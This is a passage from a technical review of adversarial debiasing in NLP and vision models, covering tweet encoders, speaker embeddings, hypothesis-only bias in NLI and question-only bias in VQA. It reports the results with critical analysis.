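| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 60.6% |
| One, 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 63.8% |
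| One, 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| One, λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| One, λ = 5 | task fails | 56.5% | 53.2% | task fails |
| Two | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% | 70.8% |
| Three | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| Five | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% | 58.6% |

No configuration brought the probe down to chance, and none was best in every case. A larger hidden layer helped with gender, made no difference for race, and at 8,000 units left age slightly easier to recover than with no adversary. On the unbalanced data, every larger adversary and every other weight gave worse results. The results vary so much from one setting to the next that some of the differences may be variation between training runs.

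Five adversaries gave the most consistent improvement but made training unstable, and accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data before rising. With ten, the network never learned the main task. A single adversary with a weight of 5 also kept it from learning sentiment, where accuracy stayed at 50%. Both failures may come from the total pressure on the encoder, which grows with each extra adversary because the objective adds up their losses. Total pressure can't fully explain them, though, since five adversaries with a weight of 1 left the sentiment task intact and one adversary with a weight of 5 did not.

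Elazar and Goldberg also trained the adversary for a while before letting it influence the encoder, reset it to random weights every few passes, gave it more layers, and added dropout, which switches off random units during training. None of these changes brought further improvement. The early training and the resets are relevant to the idea that the adversary lags behind a changing encoder, but they don't rule it out. Early training helps only at the beginning, and a reset leaves the adversary further behind for a while. They did not try training the adversary to completion between encoder updates, which would have been a more direct test.

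### Rare words, recurrent layers and overfitting

To locate the remaining racial information, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between two sentiment encoders, a baseline trained without an adversary and an adversarial encoder trained against five. Probes predicted race with 64.5% accuracy from the baseline and 54.8% from the adversarial encoder. Each encoder has a table of word vectors, called embeddings, and a recurrent layer that reads those vectors in order. They trained new probes after each swap. Giving the baseline the adversarial encoder's recurrent layer lowered accuracy to 59.3%, while giving it the adversarial encoder's embeddings instead raised accuracy to 67.8%.

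They concluded that the leakage comes mainly from the recurrent layer. The increase to 67.8% also suggests that the dialects can still be distinguished well from the guarded embeddings, and that adversarial training mostly changed how the recurrent layer uses those embeddings. The hybrids still supported sentiment classifiers with accuracies of 65.4% and 60.9%, only two to three points below the originals, even though their parts came from networks that were never trained together.

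The embeddings did contribute something, and Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words were responsible. A word that appears only a few times gets few updates, so the adversarial gradient can do little to change its vector. To test this, they trained the standard sentiment and race model ten times from different random starts, with a new probe for each. They then compared tweets that at least nine of the ten probes labelled alike with tweets on which the probes split evenly. Words found only in the consistently labelled tweets were significantly rarer. Those from correctly labelled tweets included "Naw", "Bestfrand" and "tan", which are plausible but not the most obvious signs of one dialect or the other. This fits the explanation, but the test did not include an encoder trained without an adversary, where rare words may be just as revealing.

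Those ten probes also provide some evidence that the signal is real. At least nine of them agreed on 946 tweets, and their shared answer was right for 776 of these (82%). Random guessing would produce such agreement on only about 215 of 10,000 tweets, and the shared answer would be right about half the time.

Overfitting was another possible cause. The encoder and adversary might have removed all demographic information from the encodings of the training tweets by memorising those tweets, while the encodings of new tweets still revealed it. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training a probe on 90% of the training tweets and testing it on the other 10%. The probe would have scored 50% if the information had been removed, but it scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and attribute. The information therefore remained even in the encodings of tweets that the adversary had trained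 on.

### Whether the signal exists outside the sample

A probe can also succeed by learning correlations specific to its sample. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) examined what the probes had learned. Some correlations between text and gender, such as the phrase "as a mother", hold almost everywhere. Others hold only in one kind of text, and some are accidents of a particular sample. The dataset had only 436 authors, many with hundreds of tweets, so a probe could do well by picking up individual authors' favourite topics.

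Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for gender and age, and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who were not in the training data. They then applied the same probes to other collections, including tweets by 100 new authors whom they labelled themselves. Chance is again 50%, and asterisks mark results that differ significantly from it.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
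|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out authors, same dataset | 67.9%* | 53.5%* | 56.8%* | 53.7%* |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6%* | 50.7%* |
| Blogs | 50.6%* | 55.1%* | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the original dataset, almost all the leakage disappears. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on patterns specific to the sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text. They also showed 28 people the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently by gender, and their ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors. This is weaker evidence because classifiers often use patterns that people overlook.

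This is a serious objection to the broader claim that these encoders had stored age and gender, but a much weaker one to the claim that the adversary's score is unreliable. The probes still recovered both attributes from the debiased encoder significantly better than chance on held-out authors from the same dataset. The adversary had trained on that dataset too, so it should also have found any sample-specific patterns. Barrett and colleagues themselves call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial debiasing does not always remove the information.

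We also can't learn much about debiasing from the new collections, because the probes failed on them even without an adversary, leaving no measured leakage for adversarial training to remove. The one clear exception was on blogs, where the probe recovered age better after adversarial training (55.1%) than before it (50.6%), for reasons that remain unclear. All of these probes were also trained on the original tweets, so their failure on hotel reviews doesn't prove that the vectors for hotel reviews lack the attribute. Those vectors may store it in a different way. Training a new probe on each collection would have distinguished between the two possibilities.

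The reply did not cover race, the attribute with the strongest results. The race corpus has millions of authors, so the probe is much less likely to have succeeded by recognising individuals, and its 59.7% on unseen tweets shows that the signal extends beyond the training sample. However, all those tweets come from the same corpus, and an automatic model assigned their labels based partly on their words. The probe may therefore have learned that model's labelling rule more than anything about the authors. The safest reading is that the debiased encoder still carried dialect, and that nobody has shown whether it carried race in any wider sense.

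### Gradient reversal on voices in 2026

The method is still in use, and the trade-off between removal and accuracy persists. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, applied it to an encoder that turns voice recordings into vectors, which are used to check whether two recordings come from the same person. They trained the encoder on 8,967 speakers from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, against separate adversaries for gender, age and accent. They then probed the vectors with a linear classifier and a small neural network.

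| Reversal weight | Gender, linear probe | Gender, neural probe | Speaker verification (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 89.7% | 91.0% | – |
| 1 | 85.4% | 77.7% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 67.5% | 70.0% | 0.62 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the system scores two recordings of one speaker as more similar than two recordings of different speakers, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.83 at a weight of 0.2, the lowest tested. By a weight of 5, the encoder had lost most of its ability to recognise speakers. The gender results for weights of 0.2 and 0.5 are omitted here because the published figures are identical to the untreated encoder's validation and test results, probably because of a copying error.

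Olijslager and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces gender leakage but does little for age and accent. Gender leakage clearly fell, but it is hard to judge how much remains because 80% of the speakers are men. If the test set has a similar mix, always answering "male" would beat the linear probe's 67.5%. The probes probably scored below that level because their training gave extra weight to the rarer classes. The neural probe's results for age (about 47%) and accent (about 41%) hardly changed with the reversal weight, but they are also below the shares of the largest groups, 56% and 51%. These figures don't establish how much information remains, or even that any does. The study also doesn't report scores for the adversaries, so readers can't tell whether they were as misleading as the one in the tweet experiments.

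A probe can also fail, as happened on a smaller dataset of voice commands. The neural probe scored 53.43% for gender at every reversal weight and from every random start, presumably because it always gave the same answer. A linear probe reached 61.8% at the lowest weight, so the vectors did contain gender information that the neural probe had failed to learn. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for chest X-rays. In an exploratory experiment with one training run per method, nonlinear probes recovered demographic information that linear ones had missed.

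## Removing the hypothesis-only shortcut from a sentence encoder

In the tweet experiments, every example was annotated with the race, gender or age that the adversary had to predict. SNLI has no such annotation for its shortcut, so Belinkov et al. (2019) trained their adversary to predict the NLI label itself from the hypothesis vector.

Belinkov and colleagues wrote two papers about the method. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, published in June, examines what remains in the hypothesis vector after training. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, published in July, derives the method from a probability model and tests whether the trained models do better on other datasets.

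The encoder has to help the task classifier predict the label while stopping another classifier from predicting the same label. These goals are compatible because the task classifier also receives the premise.

### Deriving the adversary from the premise's probability

An ordinary NLI model maximizes log p(label | premise, hypothesis), and a model can do quite well at this while ignoring the premise. Belinkov and colleagues start instead from log p(premise | hypothesis, label). Because the label is given, a cue that only reveals the label is useless. For example, if we already know that "Nobody is doing tricks" contradicts the premise, knowing that "nobody" usually signals contradiction doesn't help us predict the premise.

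Computing this probability directly would require a model of all possible premises, which they considered intractable. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) later took the generative route and reports unbiased models, but they were less accurate than ordinary classifiers, partly because there are so many possible sentences to generate. Belinkov and colleagues used Bayes' rule to rewrite the quantity:

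log p(premise | hypothesis, label) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis)

They treat the middle term as a constant, on the assumption that premises and hypotheses are independent random draws when the label is unknown. That is not true of SNLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis about a particular caption. It does little harm at this point, because the term describes the dataset and does not depend on the network's parameters. Dropping it leaves

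log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis)

This difference is small when the hypothesis already reveals the answer. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.96. If the label's probability given the hypothesis alone is 0.95, the difference is log(0.96/0.95), or 0.01. If that probability is only 1/3, the difference is log(0.96 × 3), or 1.06.

The true value of p(label | hypothesis) is also a property of the dataset, however, and no encoder can change it. If a separate network estimated it from the words, subtracting it would have no effect on the encoder. The subtraction matters only because the hypothesis-only classifier works from the encoder's own vector *v*. With *u* for the premise vector, *y* for the label and *q* for the hypothesis-only classifier's probability, training becomes

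encoder and task classifier: maximize log p(*y* | *u*, *v*) − α · log *q*(*y* | *v*)

hypothesis-only classifier: maximize β · log *q*(*y* | *v*)

Negating the upper line and averaging it over the data yields L_task − α · L_adv. This is the usual adversarial objective with the NLI label in place of a protected attribute, and Belinkov and colleagues implement it with gradient reversal. The derivation gives α = 1, but they tune both weights.

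With α = 1 and two perfect classifiers, the encoder would maximize

H(*y*|*v*) − H(*y*|*u*, *v*) = I(*y*; *u*, *v*) − I(*y*; *v*)

The right-hand side is the information that the pair of vectors contains about the label, minus the information that the hypothesis vector alone contains about the label. It is largest when the pair determines the label and the hypothesis vector contains no information about it.

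### The letter c

The July paper's artificial dataset, where matching first letters mean entailment and a final *c* gives the label away during training, shows that both can happen at once. Training and test sets have 1,000 examples each, spread evenly over four cases:

| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in testing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | entailed |
| a | b | b | not entailed |
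| b | bc | b | entailed |
| b | a | a | not entailed |

Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One looks for the *c*, and the other compares the first letters. The comparison is harder to learn because neither letter predicts the label by itself, and the ordinary training loss doesn't favor it. The unmodified model relied on the *c*, so it labeled every test example "not entailed" and scored 50%.

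Suppose the encoder discards the *c*. The hypothesis vector then stands for either *a* or *b*, and half the examples with each letter are entailed, so the vector is independent of the label. The premise and hypothesis vectors together still determine the label exactly, so removing this shortcut does not reduce accuracy.

Removing the shortcut completely is also easy in this model, which represents a string as the sum of its letters' vectors. The average vector of the entailed hypotheses differs from that of the others by exactly the vector for *c*, so complete removal means shrinking that vector to zero.

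Test accuracy depended on the two weights. Belinkov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 20, and for each α the model reached 100% only once β was large enough:

| α | Smallest β that gave 100% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 |

Every larger β also gave 100%. Smaller values gave 50%, except for one score of 75% at α = 1 and β = 2.5.

All of these models learned the training set perfectly, so the failures come from learning the wrong rule. The switch between the rules is abrupt, probably because the task classifier can still use a partly shrunken *c* by giving it more weight. The reversed gradient has to overcome the task gradient, which pushes to make *c* easier to read.

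The overall strength of the adversarial term doesn't explain the whole pattern. The method fails with α = 5 and β = 1, whose product is 5, but succeeds with α = 0.1 and β = 3.5, whose product is only 0.35. β scales the hypothesis-only classifier's own updates and, according to the paper, may also scale the reversed gradient. The table therefore can't show whether success required a faster-learning adversary or a stronger reversed gradient.

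A score of 100% is also weaker evidence of removal than it looks. A model could answer "entailed" whenever the hypothesis contains a *c* and compare first letters otherwise. It would still be relying on the shortcut, yet it would get every training and test example right. A test pair such as premise *a* with hypothesis *bc* would have exposed this.

In this example, the letter *c* plays no part in the entailment rule, so an encoder can merge *ac* with *a* without losing information the task needs. In real sentences, however, the cues have meanings. For hypothesis vectors to be independent of the label, the hypotheses sharing each vector would need the same label proportions as the whole dataset. "Nobody is doing tricks", one of a group of sentences that are always contradictions, would have to share its vector with sentences that are mostly entailed or neutral, perhaps "Somebody is doing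 tricks". The task classifier could then no longer tell the two apart, even with the premise.

### Swapping in random premises

Belinkov and colleagues also tried a method without a separate adversary. It estimates p(label | hypothesis) by averaging the task classifier's predictions over many premises. They replace the premise in a chosen fraction of training pairs with one from another example and keep the original label. The classifier learns to predict that label, and gradient reversal trains the hypothesis encoder to prevent the classifier from doing so. They block the gradient to the premise encoder because a random premise offers no reliable information for updating it.

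The task classifier and the adversary are thus the same network. Belinkov and colleagues chose this design because a separate, poorly trained adversary could make a vector look free of the shortcut when it is not. They compare this danger to a neural cryptography experiment in which two networks seemed to communicate in secret until a closer look showed that the eavesdropping network could decode their messages.

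This step of the derivation is wrong. It replaces the exact expression, minus the logarithm of an average probability, with minus the average of the logarithms. The paper presents the replacement as a lower bound, but by Jensen's inequality it is an upper bound. For two premises that give the label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the exact expression is −log 0.5 = 0.69 and the replacement is 1.20. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity below it rises too, so the derivation doesn't justify the method as intended. The average should also favour premises that plausibly go with the hypothesis. Drawing them uniformly relies on the independence assumption, which does matter here.

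Another problem is that the method penalises the model for predicting the original label after a swap, on the assumption that the label no longer applies. As a reviewer pointed out to Belinkov and colleagues, a neutral hypothesis often stays neutral when the premise is replaced by an unrelated one. The encoder is then penalised for a correct answer, and about a third of SNLI's pairs are neutral. The same must happen with vague hypotheses labelled as entailed, such as "There are people outdoors", which many photo captions entail. The reviewer suggested swapping premises only for entailment and contradiction, which would avoid the problem for neutral pairs.

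### Accuracy on SNLI and SNLI-hard

For the natural data, Belinkov and colleagues used InferSent with separate encoders for premise and hypothesis. They tried six values from 0.05 to 1.0 for each of the two weights and kept the combination with the best accuracy on SNLI's validation set. The "easy" column below follows from the other two and is not in their papers. It can be calculated because SNLI-hard is the 33% of the test set that fastText got wrong.

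| Model | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | SNLI-easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, unmodified | 84.22% | 68.02% | about 92% |
| With the adversary | 83.56% | 66.27% | about 92% |
| With swapped premises | 78.30% | 55.60% | about 89.5% |

Belinkov and colleagues expected lower scores on the ordinary test set because the shortcut helps there. But a model that relies less on the shortcut should lose accuracy on the easy pairs, where the cues point to the right answer, and gain accuracy on the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Instead, the adversary lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a point on the easy pairs and 1.75 points on the hard ones. Swapping premises lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on the easy pairs and more than 12 on the hard ones.

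Filtering the training data, a different method, does produce the expected pattern. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) listed phrases in SNLI's hypotheses that tend to occur with one label. They built an easy test set, where all such phrases point to the correct label, and a hard one, where they all point to wrong labels. They then deleted every training example containing a phrase that occurred with one label more than 70% of the time, which left 43.8% of the data. InferSent's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 86.4% on the easy set and rose from 58.9% to 61.5% on the hard set. Training on a random sample of the same size gave 96.9% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, so the smaller training set does not explain the improvement on hard examples. Using the same phrases to filter the data and build the test sets favours their method, but both changes are in the direction that would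 be expected if the model relied less on the shortcut.

The way Belinkov and colleagues chose their weights may partly explain their results. SNLI's validation set has the same shortcut as its training set, so picking the model with the best validation score favours models that still use the shortcut. The chosen adversarial model scored 84.58% on validation data, compared with 84.25% for the unmodified model.

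### The frozen-encoder test

The adversary did badly during training, as intended. But when Belinkov and colleagues applied the frozen-encoder test, the new probe came close to the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, which is about 69% on SNLI. As with the tweets, the adversary's failure did not show that the encoder had lost the information.

In a later replication with a similar model, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained 20 linear probes on each frozen encoder and reported the best one. With 2,048-dimensional vectors, training against a single adversary lowered the best probe's score from 66% to 62%, removing about an eighth of the leakage.

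The probe on the random encoder described earlier scored 63.26%, so most of the hypothesis-only shortcut is available from a network that has learned nothing. Ordinary training on SNLI adds only a few points. An encoder whose probe scores in the low sixties may therefore have stopped doing anything special to preserve the shortcut without having removed it. Showing that adversarial training actively removes information requires a probe score clearly below the random encoder's.

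Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the shortcut survives because InferSent's word vectors are fixed, so "nobody" and "sleeping" are as recognisable as before when they enter the encoder. They recommend applying the adversary to the word vectors as well.

Fixed word vectors surely make the shortcut easy to keep, but the encoder doesn't have to keep it, because its recurrent layer can learn to ignore part of its input. In the same experiment, premise swapping with large weights pushed the probe's score below the random encoder's, even though the fixed vectors were the same. Those models were also much worse at NLI, so they may have discarded much of the hypothesis along with the shortcut. Elazar and Goldberg's tweet encoders are further evidence that word vectors are not the whole explanation. Adversarial training could change those encoders' word vectors, yet the leakage remained, and most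 of it came from the recurrent layer.

Stronger adversarial weights did not obviously help the adversary. Belinkov and colleagues raised them to as much as 5 and found no substantial drop in SNLI accuracy and only slightly less stable models. Since a third of the labels in this task depends on cues, such small changes might suggest that the adversary had removed few of those cues, but they would also fit an encoder that had replaced the cues with real comparison of the sentences.

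### Predictions for give-away words

A probe measures what the vector contains, so Belinkov and colleagues also examined the models' predictions. For each of the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction, they calculated how often each model predicts "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains that word. Here are five of the words, with the relative change from the unmodified model.

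| Word | True contradictions | InferSent's contradictions | Change with the adversary | Change with 40% of premises swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 88% | 24% | −16% | −53% |
| Nobody | 100% | 42% | −14% | −43% |
| alone | 90% | 32% | 0% | −83% |
| asleep | 91% | 39% | +19% | −50% |
| eats | 83% | 30% | −38% | −88% |

The adversary had no consistent effect on contradiction predictions, which became rarer for four of the ten words, became more common for three and stayed the same for three. Swapping 40% of the premises reduced them for all ten words, by 43% to 88%. Belinkov and colleagues take this as evidence that premise swapping removed some of the shortcut, and that the accuracy lost to swapping on SNLI-hard reflects something more specific than a general loss of information.

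The baseline figures are hard to accept. All 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, so a model that predicts "contradiction" for 42% of them gets 58% wrong. For "sleeping", the error rate would be at least 64%. Yet the same model is right on 84% of SNLI's test pairs, and Liu and colleagues measured 97.2% accuracy for InferSent on examples whose phrases all point to the correct label. Belinkov and colleagues infer from the low figures that give-away words may not influence InferSent much, but a model that used the premises properly would also predict "contradiction" for nearly all of the examples with these words. It seems more likely that the calculation differs from its description, and the percentage changes depend on the same baseline.

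Even if the figures are right, fewer contradiction predictions are not necessarily an improvement, because "contradiction" is usually the correct answer for these words. The model might also have become less likely to predict contradiction for every hypothesis. The analysis doesn't compare these words with ordinary ones, which could rule this out. When all the premises were swapped, contradiction predictions became more common for seven of the ten words, but that model never learned the task because the ordinary NLI loss had a weight of zero.

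### Transfer to other datasets

The best evidence for the method comes from other datasets. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and, without further training, tested on twelve test sets, counting MNLI's two parts separately. For datasets with only two labels, they merged the model's three labels to match. The table gives changes in percentage points from the unmodified model. The "strong" column comes from a separate run with weights between 1.5 and 5.

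| Test set | Unmodified | Adversary | Adversary, strong | Swapped premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 68.02% | −1.75 | −4.21 | −12.42 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 58.14% | −0.47 | +2.68 | −7.06 |
| Add-One-RTE (added adjectives) | 66.15% | 0.00 | +2.84 | +17.31 |
| JOCI (common sense) | 41.50% | +0.24 | −2.21 | −1.87 |
| MPE (several premises) | 57.65% | +0.45 | +0.95 | −5.30 |
| DPR (pronouns) | 49.86% | +1.10 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
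| MNLI matched | 45.86% | +1.38 | +0.26 | −2.10 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 50.87% | +1.61 | +5.44 | +6.16 |
| MNLI mismatched | 47.57% | +1.67 | +0.62 | −3.91 |
| SICK | 25.64% | +1.80 | +10.95 | +31.11 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 38.50% | +1.99 | +3.08 | +4.71 |
| SPR (properties of participants) | 52.48% | +6.51 | +6.20 | +12.94 |

The adversary improved nine of the twelve scores, eight of them by less than two points. Premise swapping improved only five, but by much more.

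The two largest gains probably don't reflect better reasoning. On Add-One-RTE the model reached 83.5%, but always answering "not entailed" scores about 85%. The same model scored 34.6% on SNLI, which is chance level, so it had apparently stopped doing NLI at all. On SICK, accuracy rose from the unmodified model's 25.64% to 56.75%, but always answering "neutral" scores 56.7%.

The adversary's gains don't have such an obvious flaw, since its models lost only 1.11 points on SNLI on average, but they did benefit from extra tuning. For each test set, Belinkov and colleagues picked the best of 36 weight combinations on that dataset's own development data (for MNLI they tuned on one part and tested on the other, and for the GLUE set they tuned on MNLI). The unmodified model had no such weights to adjust. Choosing the best of 36 tends to produce a small improvement even when the method does nothing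 useful, and the nine gains come from differently tuned models. Someone with no labelled examples from the new dataset could not choose the weights this way.

Belinkov and colleagues argue that the pattern of gains supports their explanation. If they are right, debiasing should help most on datasets whose cues differ from SNLI's or that have none. To check which datasets share SNLI's cues, they applied a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI to each target dataset. On every dataset except MNLI, the classifier did worse than always guessing the most common label. On MNLI, it did about 10% better than that baseline. SPR, which gained the most from the adversary, has cues very unlike SNLI's, and they attribute the small gains on MNLI to the cues it shares with SNLI.

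SPR fits this account, but the other datasets don't follow it closely. DPR, Add-One-RTE, SICK and MPE have no noticeable hypothesis-only cues of their own, but the adversary raised scores on them by an average of only 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 on the two parts of MNLI. The results fit better with strong weights. The gain on MNLI fell to less than a point, and the gains on SICK, SciTail and FN+ grew, though SICK's score of 36.6% was still far below the score for always answering "neutral".

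Belinkov and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned the SNLI models on increasing amounts of data from MNLI or SICK. Starting from a debiased model made little or no difference on MNLI but usually helped on SICK, especially when there was very little new data.

### Better elsewhere, worse on SNLI-hard

SNLI-hard ought to be the fairest test of debiasing, because it has the same kinds of sentences as the training data and fewer misleading cues. Yet it is one of only two test sets in the main experiment where the adversary reduced accuracy. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard still contains cues, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned it might, which would put a model without the shortcut at a disadvantage. Such cues may remain, but they can't easily explain the loss. The easy pairs contain more helpful cues than the hard ones, so losing the shortcut should have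 reduced accuracy more on the easy pairs. With strong weights, accuracy fell by less than a point on the easy pairs and by 4.2 points on the hard ones.

A reviewer proposed an explanation that fits better, a general loss of information about the hypothesis. If training removes detail from the hypothesis vector, the model has less to compare with the premise. Performance should drop most on hard examples, because the remaining cues can't make up for the missing detail.

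However, the comparison with the other datasets isn't quite fair. The SNLI-hard scores in the July paper are identical to those in the June paper, so they presumably come from the models with the best accuracy on ordinary SNLI validation data. For most other datasets, the weights were chosen using examples from the dataset itself. The SNLI-hard result might have been better if it had had its own development set for tuning.

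The earlier drop on SNLI-hard may not be stable. Stacey and colleagues trained ten unmodified models and ten with a single adversary, from different random starts, and the adversary improved accuracy on SNLI-hard by 1.1 points, with a p-value of 0.07. Other transfer results also changed direction between the two studies, with MPE and mismatched MNLI going from a gain to a loss and SciTail from a loss to a gain. SPR and FN+ improved in both studies, by 10.3 and 6.8 points in the newer one.

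The unmodified models differed by even more. SICK accuracy was 25.64% in the 2019 experiments and 50.61% in the replication, while SPR accuracy was 52.48% and 30.35%, respectively. Stacey and colleagues used the same architecture and obtained the original code, although they describe one encoder for both sentences. Because two nearly identical baselines can differ by more than 20 points, a gain of one or two points on a single dataset is weak evidence of the adversary's effect.

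Even if the larger gains are real, they don't show that the shortcut left the representation, because the frozen-encoder test found most of it still there. The task classifier may have learned to rely on it less, or the reversed gradient may have acted as noise that reduced overfitting to SNLI. Stacey and colleagues raise the possibility of such a side effect and argue that a convincing case needs both better transfer and a lower probe score. They sought both by training against up to twenty adversaries. An adversary trained on randomly shuffled labels would be a useful control for the noise explanation. It would disturb the encoder in much the same way but have no shortcut to find, so any gain it produced could not come from debiasing.

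## Question-only shortcuts in visual question answering: instability and lost accuracy

Visual question answering (VQA) has a shortcut much like the one in NLI. A model receives an image and a question about it, and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, note that in the VQA v1 dataset, the answer to "What sport is…" is "tennis" 41% of the time, and the answer to "Do you see a…" is "yes" 87% of the time.

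Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, report that a "blind" model, which reads only the question, scored 48.2% on the VQA v1 dataset. A similar model that also received the image scored 54.4%. VQA v2 weakens the shortcut by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers, but the blind model still scored 43.0%.

### A split with different answers

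Agrawal and colleagues divided both datasets into new training and test sets called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions that share the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. For example, "What color is the…" questions answered "white" may go into the training set while those answered "black" go into the test set. In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "What sport…" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

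Giving the most common training answer for each question opening scores 35.1% on VQA v1 but only 8.4% on VQA-CP v1. It would score zero if the annotators never disagreed. Models that use the image also lose accuracy. The stacked attention network (SAN), widely used at the time, fell from 55.9% to 26.9%.

### The question-only adversary and the entropy term

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) trained the question encoder against an adversary that predicts the answer from the question vector alone. They added this adversary, a network with 256 hidden units, to SAN and to a stronger model, UpDn, which uses the objects a detector finds in the image.

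The setup is the same as in the NLI experiments, but it conflicts more sharply with the task. Any of the three NLI labels is possible for most hypotheses, whereas a question legitimately rules out nearly every answer on the list. The answer to "What color…" should be a color, and the model can't get that information from the image, which doesn't show what was asked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a strong adversary removes even this information from the question vector.

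They therefore added a second term, the difference between two entropies:

L_H = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

The adversary's predictions give the first entropy and the main model's give the second. Training increases the difference, so that the answer is uncertain from the question alone but clear once the image is added. They argue that it is reasonable to expect the sky to be blue, but that looking at the picture should sharpen or change that belief. Only the question encoder learns from this term, because the main classifier could otherwise increase the difference by becoming overconfident.

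| Model and test set | Unmodified | Adversary | Entropy term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, VQA-CP v1 | 26.88% | 28.02% | 27.83% | 43.43% |
| SAN, VQA-CP v2 | 24.96% | 27.24% | 25.75% | 33.29% |
| UpDn, VQA-CP v2 | 39.74% | 40.08% | 40.43% | 41.17% |

The adversary had little effect by itself, and the large gains came from the combination. When the models were retrained on the ordinary datasets, the combination lowered SAN's accuracy by 3.7 points on VQA v1 and both models' accuracy by less than a point on VQA v2.

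Ramakrishnan and colleagues also score yes/no questions, number questions and all others separately. Calculated from these scores, yes/no questions make up about 41% of the VQA-CP v1 test set and 29% of the v2 test set. They account for 16.1 of SAN's 16.6-point gain on v1, where its yes/no score rose from 35.3% to 74.2% and its score on "other" questions hardly moved. UpDn gained 23 points on yes/no questions but lost more than 10 on "other" questions. Only SAN on v2 improved clearly on both. The 28.02% reported for the adversary alone on v1 is doubtful, because by the same calculation its scores on the three question types average about 25.1%, which is below the unmodified model.

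As evidence that the question vector had lost information, they report that a question-only classifier scored 24.84% on the training set with the ordinary SAN encoder and 13.85% with the debiased one. The second figure appears to be the adversary's own score. If so, a newly trained probe might have recovered much more information, as Elazar and Goldberg found with tweets.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

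Grand and Belinkov applied the adversary, without the entropy term, to another implementation of UpDn. They held out 10% of the VQA-CP training questions to test the same trained model on questions with familiar answer frequencies. They also retrained the model on the ordinary datasets.

| Dataset and model | VQA-CP test | Held-out training questions | Ordinary VQA, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, unmodified | 37.87% | 65.79% | 62.68% |
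| v1, adversary | 45.69% | 46.94% | 46.34% |
| v2, unmodified | 38.80% | 67.76% | 63.27% |
| v2, adversary from the start | 36.33% | 50.63% | 48.78% |
| v2, adversary phased in | 42.33% | 56.90% | 51.92% |

They reproduced the gain on VQA-CP and set a new record on both versions, although on v2 the adversary helped only when they phased it in gradually. The losses elsewhere were larger than first reported, with accuracy on the held-out questions falling by 18.9 points on v1 and 10.9 on v2. Across their runs on v1, models that did better on the test set tended to do worse on the held-out questions.

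The missing entropy term can't fully explain the disagreement, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues lost no more than about four points without it. Grand and Belinkov suspect that the implementations differed, but they could not check because the earlier code was not public.

### Yes/no questions gained and the rest lost

On VQA-CP v1, the adversary raised the yes/no score by 35.1 points, lowered the number score by 1.0 and lowered the score on other questions by 15.7. Weighted by their share of the test set, the yes/no questions added 14.5 points to the overall score and the other questions took away 6.6. The changes were even larger for some openings:

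| Opening words | Unmodified | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| is there a | 16.8% | 93.4% |
| does the | 24.0% | 94.3% |
| is this | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| what color is the | 47.7% | 21.4% |
| what kind of | 51.4% | 35.5% |
| how many | 15.9% | 13.0% |

Grand and Belinkov also looked at individual mistakes. Asked which animal a picture showed, the debiased model answered "beach". In another case, it focused on an orange parrot instead of the part of the image that the question was about. It also struggled where ordinary knowledge would have helped, as with the color of mustard. They conclude that the adversary can make a model depend on whatever stands out in the image and ignore the question. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had predicted this damage from a strong adversary.

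### Higher scores without the image

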